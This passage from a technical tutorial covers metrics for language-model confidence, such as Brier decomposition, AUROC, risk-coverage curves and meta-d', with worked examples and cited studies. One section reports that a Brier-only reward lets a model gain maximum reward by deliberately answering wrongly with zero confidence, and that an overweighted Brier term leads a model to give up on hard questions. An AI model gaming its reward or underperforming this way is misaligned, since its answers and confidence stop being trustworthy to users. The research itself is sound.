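| Verbalised confidence | 0.037 | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

ECE ranks the three signals in exactly the opposite order to resolution and the Brier score. Compared with verbalised confidence, agreement loses about 0.006 through worse calibration and gains about 0.032 through better resolution. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that its calibration suffers because ten samples give a coarse score that is often close to 0 or 1. (The parts do not add up exactly to the Brier scores because, as Siegert explains, binning replaces each confidence with the average of its bin.)

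Verbalised confidence has a low ECE because its values stay near the base rate, the overall share of correct answers, which was 28% on these questions. A constant confidence of 0.28 would have an ECE of 0, a resolution of 0 and a Brier score of 0.202. Small departures from the base rate add little resolution because the formula squares them. If half the answers had a confidence of 0.23 and half had 0.33, and each value matched the share of correct answers in its half, resolution would be only 0.0025.

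The researchers had also recalibrated the confidence values separately for each combination of model and task. This probably helped produce the clustering, since the best calibrated value for an uninformative rating is the base rate. In nine of the ten combinations that supplied the 842 questions, the recalibrated verbalised confidence never went above 0.50.

The separate recalibration also makes the resolution figures harder to interpret. A signal that gave only the average accuracy for each combination would have some resolution across the pooled questions, even if it could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers within any combination. Recalibration raised the pooled rank correlation between verbalised confidence and the probe from 0.086 to 0.83, and Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of the increase to differences in difficulty. Some of the resolution of all three signals must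 also come from these differences, so the true gap in sensitivity could be larger or smaller than twofold.

The matched questions also cover only a third of the combinations and exclude the 7-billion-parameter base model, which used almost only two of the five verbal labels. The reversal between ECE and resolution is clear on these questions, but it comes from one family of small models.

### Rewarding models with the Brier score

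Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which gives a model no incentive to state its confidence honestly. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) subtracted each answer's Brier score from this reward. If a model honestly states its chance p of being right, its expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model still has an incentive to choose the answer most likely to be correct.

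*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward by starting with a user who wants an answer only if the model's confidence is above some threshold, then averaging the reward over all possible thresholds.

The correctness term is essential because, with the Brier score alone, a model can get the maximum reward by deliberately answering wrongly with zero confidence. If a model honestly reports its probability p of being correct, its expected reward is −p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0 at both p = 0 and p = 1. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with only the Brier score as its reward, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets.

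Giving the Brier score too much weight can discourage a model from trying to answer hard questions. At twice the weight of correctness, the expected reward is negative whenever p is below 0.50, so the model does better by giving up. On a version of the question set HotpotQA with some of the source texts removed, Tan and colleagues measured 21.0% accuracy on the hard questions when they rewarded only correctness, 20.3% with equal weights, and 9.6% with the double weight. The double weight did almost no harm on one mathematics set and reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another, so the theory predicts the incentive better than the outcome of a given training run.

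Most of the gain from this training can come from calibration. Damani and colleagues compared it with training on correctness alone, using their own version of HotpotQA. Accuracy was about the same, at 62% to 63%, but the Brier score of verbalised confidence fell from 0.37 to 0.21. A constant confidence equal to the accuracy would have scored about 0.23. Sensitivity also improved, with AUROC rising from 0.50 to 0.69, but the token probabilities of the model trained only on correctness had an AUROC of 0.72. Those probabilities had a Brier score of 0.36 because they were far too high.

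Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, applied the same reward to three model families. Averaged over four question sets, the trained models in every family had lower ECE and lower AUROC than the original models. However, Yu and colleagues measured the original models' confidence by agreement among samples but used the trained models' stated confidence, so the lower AUROC doesn't show that the training reduced sensitivity.

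## AUROC and other rank measures

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which comes from signal detection theory. It depends only on the order in which confidence ranks the answers, and it needs no bins. Unlike resolution, it falls below 0.5 when confidence tends to be higher on wrong answers. AUROC suits comparisons between different kinds of confidence. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) preferred it to expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score because verbalised confidence is often badly scaled and agreement among samples comes in coarse steps.

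### Drawing the curve

We start with a threshold above every confidence value and lower it one value at a time. At each threshold, we compute the share of correct answers with confidence at or above it (the type 2 hit rate) and the corresponding share of wrong answers (the type 2 false-alarm rate). We plot each pair as a point, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. Q has two confidence levels, so its curve has three points.

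| Threshold | Correct answers at or above it | Wrong answers at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.99 | 0 of 80 (0) | 0 of 20 (0) |
| 0.99 | 70 of 80 (0.875) | 5 of 20 (0.25) |
| 0.90 | 80 of 80 (1) | 20 of 20 (1) |

Straight lines join the points. The area under the first line is ½ × 0.25 × 0.875 = 0.109, and the area under the second is 0.75 × ½ × (0.875 + 1) = 0.703, for a total of 0.8125. P and R each have a single confidence level, so their curves are straight lines from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and each area is 0.5.

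Counting pairs gives the same result. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) writes the area as

AUROC = P(correct answer has higher confidence) + ½ P(tie)

for one correct and one wrong answer drawn at random. Q has 80 × 20 = 1,600 such pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 1,050 of them and the lower confidence in 50, and the other 500 are ties. So the score is (1,050 + 250) ÷ 1,600 = 0.8125.

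The calculation uses only the order of the two values, 0.99 and 0.90. Replacing them with 0.93 and 0.40, or even with 0.02 and 0.01, leaves the score unchanged, while swapping them lowers it to 0.1875. AUROC therefore doesn't change under any rescaling that preserves the order, but for the same reason it can't show whether the numbers are usable as probabilities.

Accuracy doesn't directly affect AUROC either. If we removed four of every five errors at each of Q's levels, its accuracy would rise to 95%, but its AUROC would still be 0.8125. R has the same accuracy but an AUROC of 0.5.

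AUROC doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, so it can compare a stated percentage with a token probability. *Not One Belief* (2026) did this for questions asked in conversation. Before the user tried to persuade the model, verbalised confidence had an AUROC of 0.564, while the likelihood of the answer and a probe both had about 0.85. Afterwards, the AUROC of verbalised confidence rose to 0.729 and that of likelihood fell to 0.630. The probe's fell to 0.649 because it now tracked which answer the model would keep rather than which was true.

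### Ties, coarse scales and crowding at the top

AUROC is free of bias only while different ratings stay different, though Fleming and Lau call it bias-free. In a two-choice task, the unbiased ideal observer described earlier has confidence equal to the exact probability that its answer is correct. With a d' of 2 and a fine confidence scale, its AUROC is about 0.80. Now suppose it can report only "high" or "low", with the same evidence and answers, and we vary only how sure it must be before it reports "high".

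| Reports "high" when the chance of being right is above | Share of "high" ratings | AUROC | Gamma | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 95% | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 48% | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| 98% | 17% | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.19 |

With two ratings, the curve has only one point between its corners, and the straight lines joining them cut off some of the area under the finer curve. How much they cut off depends on the observer's bias, that is, where the observer switches from "low" to "high". For example, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes a fine-tuned model that states only 5% or 95%, so its AUROC partly reflects where it switches between the two.

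A confidence scale from 0 to 100 doesn't help if a model uses only the top of it. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven small models 524 trivia questions. On average, 91.7% of the readable confidence ratings were 95 or higher. The AUROCs still ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, which Cacioli attributes to the few lower ratings. A reviewer checking the most doubtful 30% of answers would soon run out of ratings below 95 and have to choose the rest by small differences between 95 and 100, if there were any.

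Cacioli argues that rescaling can't repair such ratings because it can't add an order that they lack. But the study used one short prompt for numerical ratings, and a different prompt might spread them out.

### Gamma and phi

The last two columns of the table show older measures. Phi is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between confidence and correctness. For Q it is 0.58, and its square, 0.33, is the ratio of resolution to uncertainty from the Brier score. Gamma counts pairs as AUROC does but leaves out the ties:

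gamma = (pairs with the correct answer higher − pairs with it lower) ÷ (sum of the two)

For Q this is (1,050 − 50) ÷ 1,100 = 0.91.

According to Fleming and Lau, gamma became common in memory research after the psychologist Nelson recommended it because it does not assume bell curves. Katyal and Fleming say that both correlations work on any task. Their weakness is that bias affects them. In the table, gamma rises steadily as the observer becomes more reluctant to report "high", even though the observer's evidence stays the same.

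Gamma and AUROC are more closely related than these figures suggest. Higham and Higham (2018), in *New improved gamma*, show that the true value of gamma is twice the true area under the ROC curve, minus one. They ran 36 simulations with 3.6 million virtual participants, and in 31 of them, estimating gamma from the curve gave a value closer to the true one than the usual formula did.

The advantage doesn't always hold. The observer's true gamma is about 0.60, but its two-rating curves would give 0.12, 0.43 and 0.19, two of which are further from 0.60 than the usual formula's values. With a fine scale and few ties, gamma adds little to AUROC. *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* still computed AUROC, phi and three measures based on meta-d', so that its results would not depend on one measure's assumptions.

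### Why a perfect observer's score changes

On a fine confidence scale, the ideal observer's AUROC is about 0.66 when its d' is 1 (69% accuracy) and about 0.80 when its d' is 2 (84%), even though its metacognition is perfect in both cases.

The difference comes from the task. The observer chooses its answer by which side of the criterion the evidence falls on, and its confidence depends on how far the evidence is from the criterion. Close to the criterion, either kind of stimulus could have produced the evidence, so the answer is nearly a guess. Guggenmos (2021) explains in *Measuring metacognitive performance* that even an ideal observer can't predict which of its guesses will be right.

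At a d' of 1, 28% of the observer's answers have less than a 60% chance of being right, and 5% have more than a 90% chance. At a d' of 2, the figures are 10% and 48%. Correct answers are easier to separate from wrong ones at the higher d' because fewer answers are near-guesses and most of the remaining errors lie close to the criterion, where confidence is low.

Guggenmos also simulated imperfect observers and found that AUROC rose with d' even when the noise in their confidence ratings was held constant. According to Fleming and Lau, AUROC also depends on the position of the type 1 criterion. Experimenters who use AUROC on people therefore try to match task performance between the groups or conditions they compare. Mixing easy and hard questions can also raise AUROC.

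A language model's AUROC can rise while its accuracy falls. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested three small models at different temperatures, where a higher temperature makes a model's choice of words more random. Confidence was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Between the lowest and highest temperatures, AUROC rose by 0.071 to 0.146 in all six combinations of model and question set, while accuracy fell. One model's accuracy on trivia questions dropped from 59.2% to 33.6%. The automatic grader missed about 30% of correct answers, so the exact values are uncertain.

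Cacioli attributes the rise to a wider spread of confidence values, not to better knowledge. One likely reason is that random sampling produces some answers to which the model assigns low probability, and these errors are easy to detect.

The effect of accuracy on AUROC thus depends on which errors a model makes. Suppose Q learns the answers to five questions it got wrong, which raises its accuracy to 85%, and keeps all its confidence ratings. Its AUROC rises from 0.81 to 0.94 if these are the five questions it got wrong with 0.99 confidence, but falls to 0.75 if they are five of the fifteen it got wrong with 0.90 confidence.

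### The atlas of 33 models

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, computed AUROC for 33 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In March and April 2026, each model answered 250 questions in each of six domains from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. The models gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer, without being prompted to reason first.

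AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. The average across models was highest in applied and professional subjects (0.750) and lowest in formal reasoning (0.655) and natural science (0.662).

The atlas did not compare AUROC at matched accuracy, and accuracy ranged from 38.8% to 95.1%. Cacioli only checked whether the differences in AUROC between domains followed accuracy, and they did not in any simple way. Applied subjects had the lowest average accuracy of the six domains, and the correlation between accuracy and AUROC within models was 0.01.

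That check doesn't cover the ranking of models. The least accurate model has the lowest AUROC, and Opus 4.6, one of the two most accurate, has the highest. Comparing Opus 4.6 with Gemini 3 Flash is fairer because both had an accuracy of 95.1%. Gemini 3 Flash's AUROC was lower, at 0.731. Accuracy can't explain that gap, although each score is based on only about 73 errors.

The atlas's results for individual domains are unreliable because many are based on few errors. Half of the 198 combinations of model and domain had 20 errors or fewer. When Cacioli split the questions into random halves, the models' overall AUROCs correlated at 0.87 between the halves, but the median correlation for a single model's profile across the six domains was only 0.16. The overall scores are therefore fairly repeatable, but the atlas doesn't reliably show in which domains a particular model best judges its own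 answers.

AUROC can rise from one version of a model to the next for two reasons. The newer model may stop making confident errors, as when Q learned the five answers it had got wrong with 0.99 confidence, or it may become less confident in the errors it still makes. AUROC rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B. Gemma 3 had answered 321 questions wrongly with a confidence of at least 70, and Gemma 4 got 83% of them right. On the rest, Gemma 4's confidence was only 2.7 points lower than Gemma 3's. Cacioli concludes that most of the gain came from removing errors.

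AUROC rose from 0.708 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.798 for Opus 4.5. The newer model corrected only 35% of the 80 errors and lowered its confidence by 7.9 points on the rest, which looks more like better self-monitoring than better accuracy. AUROC alone would not have distinguished the two.

Data handling can matter more than either process. In the first version of the atlas, 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 ratings were a default of 50, which the software filled in when it found no rating. Right and wrong answers both received this default, which pulled the AUROC towards 0.5. The resulting score of 0.530 looked like very poor metacognition. Without the defaults it was 0.800, though this was based on only 518 answers, which may not be typical.

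The scores also depend on how researchers ask for confidence. On another set of questions, 20 of the same models had decided whether to keep or withdraw each answer and whether to bet on it. The rank correlation between their AUROCs on that test and in the atlas was 0.00. The questions differed too, so the rating format may be only part of the reason.

### Raising AUROC by training

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained small models to report whether they knew the answer to a trivia question. A model answered the question and, in a separate conversation, replied "yes" or "no" when asked whether it knew the answer. It scored two points for a right answer with a "yes", none for a wrong answer with a "yes", and one point otherwise. The training method made many copies of the model with small random changes to its weights, then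 moved the model's weights towards those of the highest-scoring copies.

Park and colleagues computed AUROC from token-probability confidence, which is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". All three Qwen2.5 models scored about 0.75 after training.

| Qwen2.5 model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Type 2 d' before | Type 2 d' after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
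| 1.5 billion parameters | 42.9% | 41.9% | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| 3 billion | 35.7% | 51.2% | 0.29 | 1.02 |
| 7 billion | 50.4% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.94 |

The result for the 3-billion-parameter model is hard to interpret because better answers could account for some of its gain in AUROC. The model's AUROC rose from 0.601 to about 0.75 while its accuracy rose by 15.5 points. The ideal observer gains almost as much AUROC when its accuracy rises from 69% to 84%, with no change in its metacognition. The comparison is loose because trivia is not a two-choice task.

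They can't account for it in the smallest model, whose accuracy fell by a point. Park and colleagues also taught that model facts about invented events, then trained its self-reports on ordinary trivia only. Its type 2 d' on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, while accuracy stayed at about 51%. Type 2 d' can shift with bias, so this is weaker evidence than a rise in AUROC would be, but familiarity with the subject can't explain the rise.

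### When the source of the sensitivity doesn't matter

AUROC's dependence on task performance may not be a flaw for someone choosing a system. The ideal observer with a d' of 2 is more useful than the one with a d' of 1 to a reviewer who checks low-confidence answers, but a score corrected for performance would rate the two as equal. The reviewer still has to look at accuracy separately, since P and R have the same AUROC.

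The argument is different when someone claims that training improved a model's self-monitoring. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a model trained to decline questions with its untrained version. They withheld the untrained version's least confident answers, and both versions answered the same share of questions. At a fixed share, a system can make fewer errors only by answering better or by choosing better which answers to withhold.

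In Zhang and colleagues' results, averaged over nine combinations of model and question set, the untrained models had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that the trained models declined. The figure was 84.6% when answers were withheld based on how well sampled answers agreed in meaning. The trained models still made fewer errors, but because they answered more questions correctly, not because they judged better when to abstain.

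## Selective risk curves

A system can give only the answers in which its confidence is high, and withhold the rest or pass them to a person. AUROC measures how well confidence ranks the answers, but not how many errors remain among those the system gives. Risk-coverage curves show this directly, and several metrics condense them into one number.

### Drawing the curve

We rank the answers by confidence and withhold them one at a time, starting with the least confident. Coverage is the share of questions still answered, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. The curve plots selective risk against coverage. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, plotted this curve for an image classifier with an error rate of 29%. On the half of the images where the classifier was most confident, its error rate was about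 6%.

At full coverage, Q's selective risk is 20%. Withholding its 25 answers at 0.90 leaves 75 answers with 5 errors, so the risk falls to 6.7% at 75% coverage. The remaining answers all have a confidence of 0.99, so we can't use confidence to choose which to withhold next. Withholding more at random keeps the expected risk at 6.7%. P's curve is flat at 20% and R's is flat at 5%.

A confidence threshold can give Q a coverage of only 75% or 100%, so the rest of its curve depends on how the software orders tied answers. Yu and colleagues average over all random orders of the tied answers, and the figures below do the same. If the software instead kept the order of the data file, and Q's five errors at 0.99 came first, Q's selective risk would start at 100%. Ties are common in verbalised confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at exactly 100 on 68% of Dai and Wang's questions, so any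 coverage between 0% and 68% requires choosing among equal ratings.

### AURC and excess AURC

AURC is the area under the curve, or the average selective risk over all coverage levels, so lower is better. It is 0.200 for P and 0.050 for R. Q's selective risk is 0.067 up to a coverage of 0.75. Above that, 60% of the added answers are wrong, so the risk at coverage c is 0.6 − 0.4/c. The areas under these two parts of the curve are 0.050 and 0.035, so Q's AURC is 0.085.

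Even a perfect ranking has an AURC above 0, because at high coverage the model has to give some of its wrong answers. For an error rate e, Geifman and colleagues approximate the lowest possible value as

best AURC = e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e)

The lowest possible area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is 0.021 at an error rate of 20% and 0.001 at 5%. Subtracting this minimum from the AURC gives the excess AURC, which was intended for comparisons across different problems. The excess AURC is 0.179 for P, 0.063 for Q and 0.049 for R.

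R therefore scores better on both metrics, although its confidence is uninformative. Subtracting the best possible value doesn't remove the effect of accuracy, because a bad ranking adds little to the AURC of a model with few errors. Any model with 95% accuracy would get the same excess AURC as R if its answers were ranked at random.

*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) solves this by dividing the excess AURC by its value for a random ranking. The resulting normalised AURC is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. It is 0.36 for Q and 1 for both P and R.

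The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) expresses the same idea, but higher scores are better. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the improvement over random withholding achieved by ranking answers by confidence, divided by the improvement a perfect ranking would achieve. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) defines it using AURC, so it equals 1 minus the normalised AURC. Q scores 0.64, and P and R score 0. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, uses PRR as its main metric because many other metrics of selective answering mix accuracy with ranking quality.

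### AUGRC and its relation to AUROC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to averaging selective risk over coverage levels because it ignores the withheld cases. They instead divide the number of accepted errors by the total number of questions and call the result generalised risk. AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalised risk against coverage.

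For Q, generalised risk rises from 0 to 0.05 at 75% coverage, then to 0.20 at full coverage. The area under the curve is ½ × 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × ½ × (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.050.

AUGRC also follows from AUROC and accuracy. Suppose we draw two answers at random from a large set and use the first as the cut-off, so that the system gives every answer ranked above it. AUGRC is the probability that the second answer is wrong and the system gives it anyway. If both answers are wrong, the second ranks above the first half the time. If the first is right and the second is wrong, the second ranks above the first with probability 1 − AUROC. Adding the two cases gives

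AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × error rate + ½ × (error rate)²

For Q this is 0.1875 × 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.050, as before. P scores 0.100 and R scores 0.025, so R again ranks best.

We can remove accuracy by scaling AUGRC between its values for a random and a perfect order. A random order has an AUROC of 0.5 and an AUGRC of half the error rate. A perfect order leaves only the last term of the formula. Then

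(random − actual) ÷ (random − perfect) = (AUROC − ½) ÷ ½ = 2 × AUROC − 1

because accuracy × error rate appears in both differences and cancels. Q scores (0.100 − 0.050) ÷ (0.100 − 0.020) = 0.625.

| Model | AURC | Excess AURC | AUGRC | PRR (from AURC) | Scaled AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.200 | 0.179 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0.085 | 0.063 | 0.050 | 0.64 | 0.625 |
| R | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |

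Only the last two columns rank Q first. The last one contains no information beyond AUROC and shares its dependence on d'.

PRR removes almost all of the effect of accuracy. If we remove four of every five errors at each of Q's confidence levels, AUROC stays at 0.8125 but PRR rises from 0.64 to 0.66. PRR also has a second version. Agnimo and colleagues credit PRR to earlier work by Malinin and Gales, whose curves correspond to generalised risk, according to Traub and colleagues. A ratio based on those curves equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so two papers can report slightly different PRRs for the same data.

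The larger difference between AURC and AUGRC is the weight they give to confident errors. Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get two wrong. Ranked by confidence, one model's errors are first and last, and the other's are fifth and sixth. Both models have an AUROC of 0.5 and the same AUGRC, but the first has an AURC of 0.30 and the second 0.15. An error in first place raises selective risk at every coverage level, most of all when the system answers only a few questions. Among 100 answers, an error in first place adds 0.052 to AURC, about seven times as much as an error in 50th place. For AUGRC, the ratio is about two.

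Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence methods on six image datasets and found that replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. In one case, a method scored better on AURC than another despite lower accuracy and a poorer confidence ranking, because a few of the other method's 446 errors had very high confidence. The images behind those few errors were ambiguous or mislabeled.

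Grading errors could have the same effect when evaluating language models. An automatic grader that marks a confident right answer as wrong puts a false error near the top of the ranking, where AURC is most sensitive. AURC's weighting may still suit someone who plans to accept only a small share of answers, the most confident ones.

Risk curves have an advantage over AUROC when answers can be partly right. Agnimo and colleagues give each long answer a continuous score based on how many of its claims the evidence supports and how much the answer covers. To compute AUROC, they have to count every answer scoring below 0.5 as an error, but PRR can use the scores directly.

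### When accuracy should count

A company choosing a system to deploy has good reason to prefer R. Q must withhold 25 answers to match R's five errors, so R is better whenever withholding an answer has any downside. R's selective risk is also lower than Q's at every coverage level. Traub and colleagues argue that a metric should reward both making fewer errors and catching more of them, so they count AUROC's insensitivity to accuracy as a flaw.

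That argument doesn't apply to claims about self-knowledge. If training turned P into R, its AURC would fall from 0.200 to 0.050 and its AUGRC from 0.100 to 0.025, even though its confidence would still not help distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

Zhang and colleagues observed a similar pattern in practice. They trained three models by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, then tested them on three sets of factual questions with four sources of confidence. Accuracy rose by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every setting. AURC improved in 28 of the 36 combinations of model, question set and confidence source, but in many of those AUROC got worse, meaning that confidence became less useful for telling errors from correct answers.

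When Zhang and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed only the source of confidence, higher AUROC generally went with lower AURC. AURC is therefore safer for comparing confidence signals on the same answers. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) uses AURC this way, to compare a probe with the probability of the option the model chose.

Another approach is to report the gain over accuracy. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), a study of models that process audio, does this with AURAC, the average accuracy over all coverage levels. When answers are scored right or wrong, AURAC equals 1 − AURC. A random order gives an AURAC equal to the model's accuracy, so the gain is 0 for P and R and 0.115 for Q. Even a perfect ranking of R's answers would gain only 0.049. The gain is useful to someone deploying the system, but it can't be used to rank models with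 different accuracies by sensitivity.

Yu and colleagues' results on Mistral-7B show how far AUROC and AUGRC can diverge when accuracy differs. They compared Rewarding Doubt, an existing method that trains a model's verbalised confidence, with their own method, which rewards correct answers for matching other samples and wrong answers for differing from them.

| Method, on HotpotQA | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | AUGRC |
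|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding Doubt | 24.6 | 0.907 | 0.302 |
| Yu and colleagues' method | 29.8 | 0.871 | 0.276 |

Rewarding Doubt has the better AUROC but the worse AUGRC. By the formula, the lowest AUGRC possible at its accuracy is about 0.284, so even a perfect ranking would not have beaten the other method's 0.276.

The model trained with Rewarding Doubt also declined to answer 34.5% of the questions. Yu and colleagues counted these refusals as errors, which lowered the model's accuracy and so worsened its AUGRC. If the refusals came with low confidence, they also raised its AUROC, because they were easy to separate from right answers. Averaged over four question sets, Rewarding Doubt had a higher AUROC than the untrained model (0.802 against 0.743) but the worst AUGRC of the five methods.

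### One coverage level, and curves that cross

A system in use operates at one point on its curve, so its users may care more about the error rate at that point than about an average over the curve. Traub and colleagues accept selective risk at a fixed coverage for this purpose. Selective risk is a poor way to compare systems that answer different shares of the questions.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of one model that answers 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. Over all questions, the first has a lower rate of wrong answers (0.05% against 8%) but also a lower overall accuracy (about 5% against 72%). Neither measure shows which model is better at choosing what to withhold, since the second might also get 99% right on its most confident 5%. Overall accuracy also counts a withheld answer as an error, while the rate of wrong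 answers counts it the same as a correct one.

Santra, Datta and Ghosh (2026) make a comparison with the same problem in *Peeking Inside LLMs*. They trained probes to detect a model's wrong predictions in legal cases and withheld the predictions that a probe flagged, so coverage differed from probe to probe. For Llama-3.1-8B on human rights cases, the system with the highest accuracy used the probe with the lowest AUROC of the four.

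| Probe | AUROC | Coverage (%) | Accuracy on answered cases (%) | Right per 100 cases | Wrong per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward features, middle layers | 0.905 | 45.8 | 79.4 | 36.4 | 9.4 |
| Attention features, last layers | 0.919 | 61.9 | 74.3 | 46.0 | 15.9 |

The AUROCs are close and come from a separate set of cases, so they don't establish that the second probe is better. The first system's higher accuracy doesn't show that it is better either, because it answers fewer cases. The second system gives about 9.6 more right answers per 100 cases and 6.5 more wrong ones. If a right answer scores 1 and a withheld answer scores 0, the second system is better when the penalty for an error is less than about 1.5. With a penalty of 4, as in the earlier example of a decision that needs true probabilities, the first is better.

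Comparing systems at the same coverage removes this difficulty, but the result can depend on the coverage chosen. Zhang and colleagues measured the selective risk of Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, before and after training for accuracy. They measured confidence by how much sampled answers agreed in meaning.

| Coverage (%) | Selective risk before training (%) | Selective risk after training (%) |
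|---|---|---|
| 14.7 | 19.8 | 36.9 |
| 32.5 | 34.5 | 40.6 |
| 47.0 | 43.8 | 42.2 |
| 50.6 | 46.3 | 43.3 |

The curves cross somewhere between 33% and 47% coverage. The trained model is better for a system that answers half the questions, but much worse for one that answers only the seventh on which it is most confident. Yu and colleagues suggest a mechanism that could explain this. A reward for correctness alone scores every wrong answer zero, so the model can learn to repeat one wrong answer. Agreement among samples then makes the error look as reliable as a right answer. Users can't choose between these models from the area under the curve alone, because the better model depends on the coverage they need.

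Rankings can also change with the range of coverage, even when the answers stay the same. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*) studied models that call software functions, where a wrong call might transfer money or delete data. They compared token-probability confidence for the whole call with agreement among ten sampled calls, and averaged the scores over eight models. Besides AUROC and normalised AURC, they computed PRR over only the first 30% or 50% of withheld calls.

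| Confidence | AUROC | Normalised AURC (lower is better) | PRR up to 30% withheld | PRR up to 50% withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

Token probability scores higher on AUROC, but agreement scores higher on PRR when the system withholds at most 30% of its calls. Ye and colleagues explain that PRR over this range depends only on the most uncertain calls, from which a deployed system chooses what to withhold, while AUROC also covers parts of the ranking that such a system never uses. The wide gap in normalised AURC probably comes from the most confident calls. The models assigned most tokens a probability near 1, so all ten samples could agree on a wrong call, and AURC penalises such confident errors heavily.

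The reversal of 0.03 is smaller than the typical standard error for a single model, which is about 0.05. Agreement did beat token probability at 30% on all eight sets of requests that the available functions could satisfy, but four of those sets were combinations of the other four. On the two sets that included impossible requests, token probability did better at 30% too.

The metrics differed more consistently when the token-probability score was modified to use only the tokens that affect what the call does, such as function names and parameter values, and to ignore punctuation that the format requires. PRR improved on all ten sets of requests at both limits, while the median change in AUROC across models was close to zero and its direction varied between sets. On requests that needed several calls and a choice among functions, withholding the 30% of calls that were most uncertain by this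 score raised accuracy from 79% to 86%. Whether that gain justifies withholding so many calls depends on how harmful a wrong call is compared with a refusal.

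## Meta-d' and the M-ratio

Even an observer with perfect metacognition gets a higher AUROC when its d' rises, so AUROC can't show whether a model judges its answers well or just has good evidence for them. Maniscalco and Lau (2012) argued in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings* that all existing measures had problems of this kind, and proposed expressing metacognitive sensitivity in the same units as d'.

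Meta-d' is the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual d' gives the M-ratio, the usual measure of metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 means the ratings are as informative as the evidence behind the answers allows, and a ratio of 0 means they are uninformative.

### Fitting an ideal observer to the ratings

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 negative and 1,000 positive sentences and rates its confidence in each answer as high or low. We first count its responses for each combination of true sentiment, answer and rating.

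| Sentence | "Negative", high | "Negative", low | "Positive", low | "Positive", high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 375 | 466 | 124 | 35 |
| Positive | 35 | 124 | 466 | 375 |

We can calculate d' and the criterion c from the model's answers alone. The model labeled 841 of the positive sentences and 159 of the negative sentences as positive, so d' = z(0.841) − z(0.159) = 2.00 and c = 0.

Next come the ratings. The model gave a high rating to 375 of its 841 correct "positive" answers (45%) and to 35 of its 159 wrong ones (22%). The figures for "negative" answers are the same. An ideal observer gives a high rating when the evidence x lies beyond a further point on the line, the confidence criterion c₂. For its "positive" answers,

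share of correct answers rated high = P(x > c₂, given a positive sentence) ÷ P(x > c, given a positive sentence)

share of wrong answers rated high = P(x > c₂, given a negative sentence) ÷ P(x > c, given a negative sentence)

Both shares depend on d', the distance between the two bell curves. We can therefore try several values of d'. For each one, we place c₂ so that the observer rates 45% of its correct answers high, then see what share of its errors it also rates high.

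| d' of the ideal observer | Share of errors rated high |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1.0 | 22% |
| 1.5 | 13% |
| 2.0 | 6% |

The model's 22% matches a d' of about 1, so its meta-d' is about 1. Its actual d' is 2, which makes its M-ratio about 0.5. An ideal observer with a d' of 2 would have given a high rating to about 10 of the 159 errors instead of the model's 35.

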